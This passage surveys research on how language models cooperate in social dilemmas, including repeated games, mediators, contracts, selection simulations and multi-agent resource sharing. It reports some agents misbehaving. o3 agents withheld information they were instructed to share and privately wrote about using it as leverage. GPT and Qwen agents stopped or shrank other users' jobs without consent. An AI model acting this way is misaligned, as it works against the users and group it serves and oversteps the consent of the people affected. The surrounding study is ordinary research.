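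Whether a model cooperates in the last round can depend on information about its partner. Gemini 3 models always defected at the end of Affonso's games. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with a generous partner who had a reputation for cooperating. When the partner's reputation was bad, Gemini 3 cooperated more if the partner's face had shown joy at mutual cooperation than if it had shown regret.

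Models may sometimes defect in the last round because they have learned from text about such games that players defect at the end. Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B still defected in 32 percent of last rounds, after cooperating in all of the first nine.

Researchers can also test why a model cooperates by changing who sees its choices. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to its counterpart's rewards and gave up preferred tasks more readily when its actions were public. It was still somewhat generous in private, so its cooperation seems to combine concern for the other party with concern for how others will treat it.

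### One model, many cooperation rates

Cooperation rates for the same model differ so much between studies that no single figure describes it. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8 percent of the time in Affonso's survey, between 43 and 57 percent in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, and in 96 of 100 single-round games in Li and Shirado's study. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 20 percent of the time in Affonso's survey but in every round of the ten-round games run by Pal and colleagues.

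Differences in opponents explain part of this, and so does Affonso's use of ten different games. The way Affonso's prompts labelled the moves may also have contributed. According to the supplement, the letter that stood for cooperation could change between rounds. If so, a weak model could easily misread the history. That might also explain why Llama-3.3-70B cooperated slightly more after a defection than after cooperation, which makes little sense as a strategy.

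Changing the stated goal can reverse which of two developers' models is more cooperative. Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. With no stated goal, Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after the other player had exploited it. When told to "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-5 kept to a variant of win-stay, lose-shift and was far more cooperative than Claude, while Llama played grim trigger.

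Multiplying every payoff by the same amount leaves the incentives unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that doing so substantially altered cooperation in five commercial models, often in opposite directions, and that the effect depended on the language of the prompt.

Pal and colleagues also found that the models that adjusted most sensibly to the chance of another round did not choose the most stable strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as that chance fell, in line with theory, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama did not adjust. Yet whenever the prompt stated a chance that the game would end, Llama's strategy was an equilibrium and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were not.

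Claude's strategy shows how a cooperative model can be exploited. It answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again even if the other player has defected in the meantime. An opponent who always defects therefore alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, which averages the same as cooperating, as it does against win-stay, lose-shift. But because the 5 points come first, defecting is the better choice whenever the game might end.

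### When helping costs nothing

In all these games, a model that defects may be following its incentives. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed the incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and a sender kept its own copy. Each agent earned money only from its own completed tasks but was prompted to maximise the group's total revenue.

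A selfish agent gains nothing directly by withholding a piece, so this is not a social dilemma. An agent that follows the instruction should always send the piece. The experiment therefore tests whether models follow an instruction to cooperate, and gives little evidence about whether they would resist a temptation to defect.

A group may complete few tasks because its agents refuse to share or because they fail to ask for what they need. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes every necessary request, the remaining shortfall should come mainly from agents that don't send what others ask for. When software answers every request, the shortfall should come from agents that ask for too little or fail to submit finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number completed by a simple program that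 always asks, sends and submits.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Replies automated (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

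OpenAI's o3 was clearly able to do the work, but its agents didn't send each other the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents sent the information but had trouble doing the work. o3's agents wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 percent of their private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's agents never did.

The test of willingness is flawed. Automating requests should only make the work easier, yet it cut o3-mini's score from 50 to 17 percent. Perhaps its agents shared mainly in trade, and shared less once they no longer had to ask for anything themselves.

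Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between the number of completed tasks and a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. But with only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data cannot rule out a strong relationship in either direction. The evidence for a difference between developers is stronger. With requests automated, all four OpenAI models scored 30 percent or less, and the other four scored above 70 percent. The sample is still small, though, and GPT-4.1-mini's low score may partly reflect inability.

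A small bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output. Telling the agents exactly what to do, including to send information to anyone who asked for it, raised o3's output by 83 percent and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Some of the agents' apparent unwillingness to cooperate may therefore have been a failure to work out what the group goal required.

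### Models from late 2026

Recent models still differ widely in social dilemmas. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests them in two simulated worlds. In one, agents must spend time cleaning so that apples can grow for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model from Google, kept cleaning and earned high rewards. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less.

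In the other world, agents share an orchard that grows back more slowly if they pick too much. All the models except Claude Opus 5.5 did little better than agents that pick as much as they can. Gemma 4 31B was among them, so although it was willing to clean, it did not show similar restraint when picking. The GPT models stripped the orchard early in every trial and did not learn to make it last longer. Even Claude Opus 5.5 did not fully solve either dilemma. Stronger models tended to delay the collapse of cooperation without preventing it.

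## Changing partners, agreements and selection among agents

A player who defects against a stranger and moves on escapes that partner's retaliation, but later partners may hear about the defection. Two players can also let a trusted third party decide for them, or sign a contract that penalizes defection. Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements with ordinary repeated play, using the same models and games for each.

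The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played one another and copies of themselves in the four kinds of game used in Liu and colleagues' memory experiments.

### Records, mediators and contracts

With changing partners, each player meets a random partner every round and sees a record of that partner's last three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues tried two kinds of record. A simple record covers only the partner's own rounds. A nested record also covers what the partner's earlier opponents had done before meeting that partner, and what those opponents' own partners had done.

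A mediator moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose partner delegates earns 3 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, both choices earn the same, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

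A contract moves points between players according to what they do, and takes effect only if everyone signs. If each player who cooperates collects 3 points from the other, the payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns at most 2.

In the experiment, the models had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players voted on the proposals. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

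### How well each arrangement worked

The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The figures for single games are published point averages converted to this scale.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition, same partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
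| Changing partners, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, nested record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal cooperation rates. In the trust game, they measure only how often the first player cooperates, because that choice alone determines whether the total is 20 points or 8. The second player's choice only determines how the total is divided.

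In single rounds, all the recent models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o often cooperated. Reasoning therefore can't be the only thing that makes models defect, although some earlier studies might suggest that it is.

The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so results for particular pairings are unreliable. The averages cover more than 50,000 decisions, but only four games and six models, two of which are versions of the same model. Repetition, mediators and contracts all beat both kinds of record in every game. The order among those three is less certain, since repetition did best in the trust game.

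The older GPT-4o earned the least under repetition, mediators and contracts. It often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly the better choice. But newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most under contracts but the least with both kinds of record, where the small Qwen model earned the most.

Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, because it collected payments from others. Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned under mutual defection, although its results varied widely between runs.

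### Equally possible, unequally common

Like repetition, both kinds of record can make cooperation an equilibrium if another round is likely enough. Mediators and contracts can do so even in a single round. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the equilibrium can be subgame perfect for all of these mechanisms except the simple record. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player would want to change strategy at any point, even after an unexpected defection, so the players would carry out every threat.

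The simple record makes credible threats harder to make. Suppose Carol defects on someone, and Bob punishes her by defecting when they meet. Ann then meets Bob and sees that he defected, but not what Carol had done before. If Ann punishes him for it, Bob would have been better off not punishing Carol. With a nested record, Ann can see that Bob was punishing Carol for her defection and treat him as in good standing.

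The experiment used records of three rounds. For records that short, the proof guarantees only an ordinary equilibrium, even for repetition and nested records.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how often players will cooperate. The arrangements differ in how much players must trust each other. The experiment's prisoner's dilemma paid 3, 2, 1 or 0 points and continued with 80 percent probability. Cooperating in it is worthwhile if the partner is at least 25 percent likely to play grim trigger. In the three-player public goods game, cooperation lasts only if both partners play grim trigger, so if they choose independently, each must be at least 50 percent likely to do so. This may help explain why repetition worked so much better in the prisoner's dilemma. A well-designed contract requires no trust, because cooperating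 is the best choice even against a defector.

The models usually managed to design such contracts. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent did. One good proposal was often enough because everyone could vote for it.

When partners change, a player must also trust strangers to read the record and respond sensibly. Uncertainty about others' intentions appeared in 58 percent of the models' reasoning in this setting. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, so a good reputation brought little reward. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time on partners who had just defected.

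Unlike repetition, contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and mediators need someone to run them honestly. The experiment provided both, so the agents did not have to arrange them.

### More history in the record

In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the players could see. They report that records worked less well when they covered more rounds.

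| Rounds shown | Repetition | Simple record | Nested record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Both kinds of record scored highest with two rounds, but their scores did not keep falling after three. Repetition also scored lowest at three rounds, so chance may have lowered the three-round scores. Liu and colleagues' experiments with up to 80 rounds are stronger evidence that long histories can hurt.

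As the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent, the score with simple records fell from 0.54 to 0.32. This result is harder to reconcile with theory, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

Nested records did worse than simple ones in all four games of the main experiment, but they did better in two of the five settings tested in the prisoner's dilemma. The extra information clearly didn't bring the advantage that theory suggests, though it may not have done much harm.

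### When better earners spread

Cooperation that survives among a fixed set of models might disappear if users switched to whichever model earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switching for every arrangement except the two with records, where a player's score depends on all the other players it happens to meet.

1. They recorded what each model earned on average against each of the others and against itself.
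2. They started with an imaginary population in which all six models had equal shares.
3. They calculated each model's expected payoff in that population and raised the shares of the better earners. At the rate they used, a model that earns one point more than another gains about 10.5 percent on it per step.
4. They repeated this for 1,000 steps, recalculating the expected payoffs as the shares changed.

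In single rounds, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The more cooperative models died out because others exploited them. Against the final population, GPT-4o scored −0.34, which is below the score for mutual defection.

With repeated play, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts to almost exactly 1. Models that reciprocate do well when they meet each other, so their advantage grows as they spread. Selection also raised cooperation partly by removing models that were bad at it. In the repeated traveler's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned the full 5 points a round against the final population, while GPT-4o earned 2.9 and Qwen 2.7.

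Only the models' shares changed, while their behaviour stayed the same. The result therefore shows that some of the six cooperate well with their own kind and that none of the others could profit by exploiting them, though a seventh model might have. Unlike this kind of selection, training on individual scores changes how a model plays. When Piche and colleagues trained models that way against copies of themselves, the models learned to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

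### Six agents and a shared target

A model may cooperate in response to incentives, or because it tends to cooperate in any setting. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations using a six-player game with a known last round.

Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all the players' savings with a known probability. A player who pays a fair share of 2 a round keeps 20 units if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 40 units times the chance of escaping the catastrophe. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if the risk is above 50 percent.

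Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. In groups of identical models, four of the five contributed about their fair share at every risk level above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people responded to the risk. Half the groups reached the target at 90 percent risk, and none did at 10 percent.

The table shows how many units each model paid on average. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and told the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered.

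| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A very cautious player might pay at 10 percent risk, but caution cannot explain paying when there is no risk. Concern for others cannot explain it either, since the payments help nobody. Neutral wording alone changed little, so most of the change came from the stated goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked which plan earned more at a given risk. Under the original prompt, the models still paid about the same at low and high risk.

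The models responded to their partners, but not very well. Huynh and colleagues placed each model among five programs that followed fixed rules. The model made the best possible sequence of payments in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best sequence was the fair share. When the five programs never paid, the group could not reach the target, yet Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B each paid more than 11 units after it was mathematically out of reach. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the waste.

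Groups that pay only what they need to reach a target can fail when a different model replaces one member. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 2 units almost every round, and groups made up only of copies of it always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a copy, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, and it usually failed because Qwen paid nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could still reach the target after the same shortfall because they paid more than they needed to.

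### Who counts as a competitor

Selection can favour or disfavour that last-round shortfall, depending on population size. Suppose five players pay 20 units each and a sixth pays 18, leaving the group 2 units short of the target. If the risk of losing what they have left is 90 percent, the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2, so the player who caused the failure still earns the most in the group. In a group that succeeds, however, every fair payer keeps 20.

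Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy others who earn more. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At 90 percent risk, groups then reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if the researchers picked a model at random. When 30 agents mixed in random groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. This shift from Qwen to Gemini appeared in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

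This fits the results of Tewolde and colleagues, whose method in effect assumes a very large population. A model that ruins its own group can earn more than the group's other members, but it has trouble competing with models in groups that succeed. Huynh and colleagues found that different models won when selection was weak or when they removed a candidate, so the effect of population size matters more than which models won.

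### Agents with different users

Outside the laboratory, agents seldom have a payoff table. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as good at using one another as tools but prone to trouble when dealing with lasting peers that have their own goals.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much is lost to such problems in 77 simulated scenarios with up to five recent models. Several users each wanted something from a shared resource that couldn't satisfy them all. Either one agent served everyone, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table shows results for two Claude models. For the computing budget and the code releases, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they show how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time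 and the patient who gave up a slot got a new one.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Code releases | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3 | 70.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

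The gap arises partly because a single agent sees every request at once, while separate agents have to pass on information and weigh their own user's wishes against everyone else's. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of selfishness, and it gives little evidence about reciprocity. It does show that agents often failed to adjust to each other. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

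Respecting other users' jobs did not guarantee a good group result. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because an agent had at least set priorities.

Copies of a model may easily settle on mutual cooperation, but acting alike can be a problem when they need to make different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents had to split between two services without seeing one another's choices. If they all acted on the same good news about one service, they left the other idle.

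More communication sometimes led to worse results. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time when agents could only read shared notes and the calendar, and 69.5 percent when they could also send messages. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message about someone's request.

Simple rules removed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, better than a single agent managed without those instructions. In the computing budget task, adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value helped at every team size. For group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.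 Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the same attempts were rerun without the rule.
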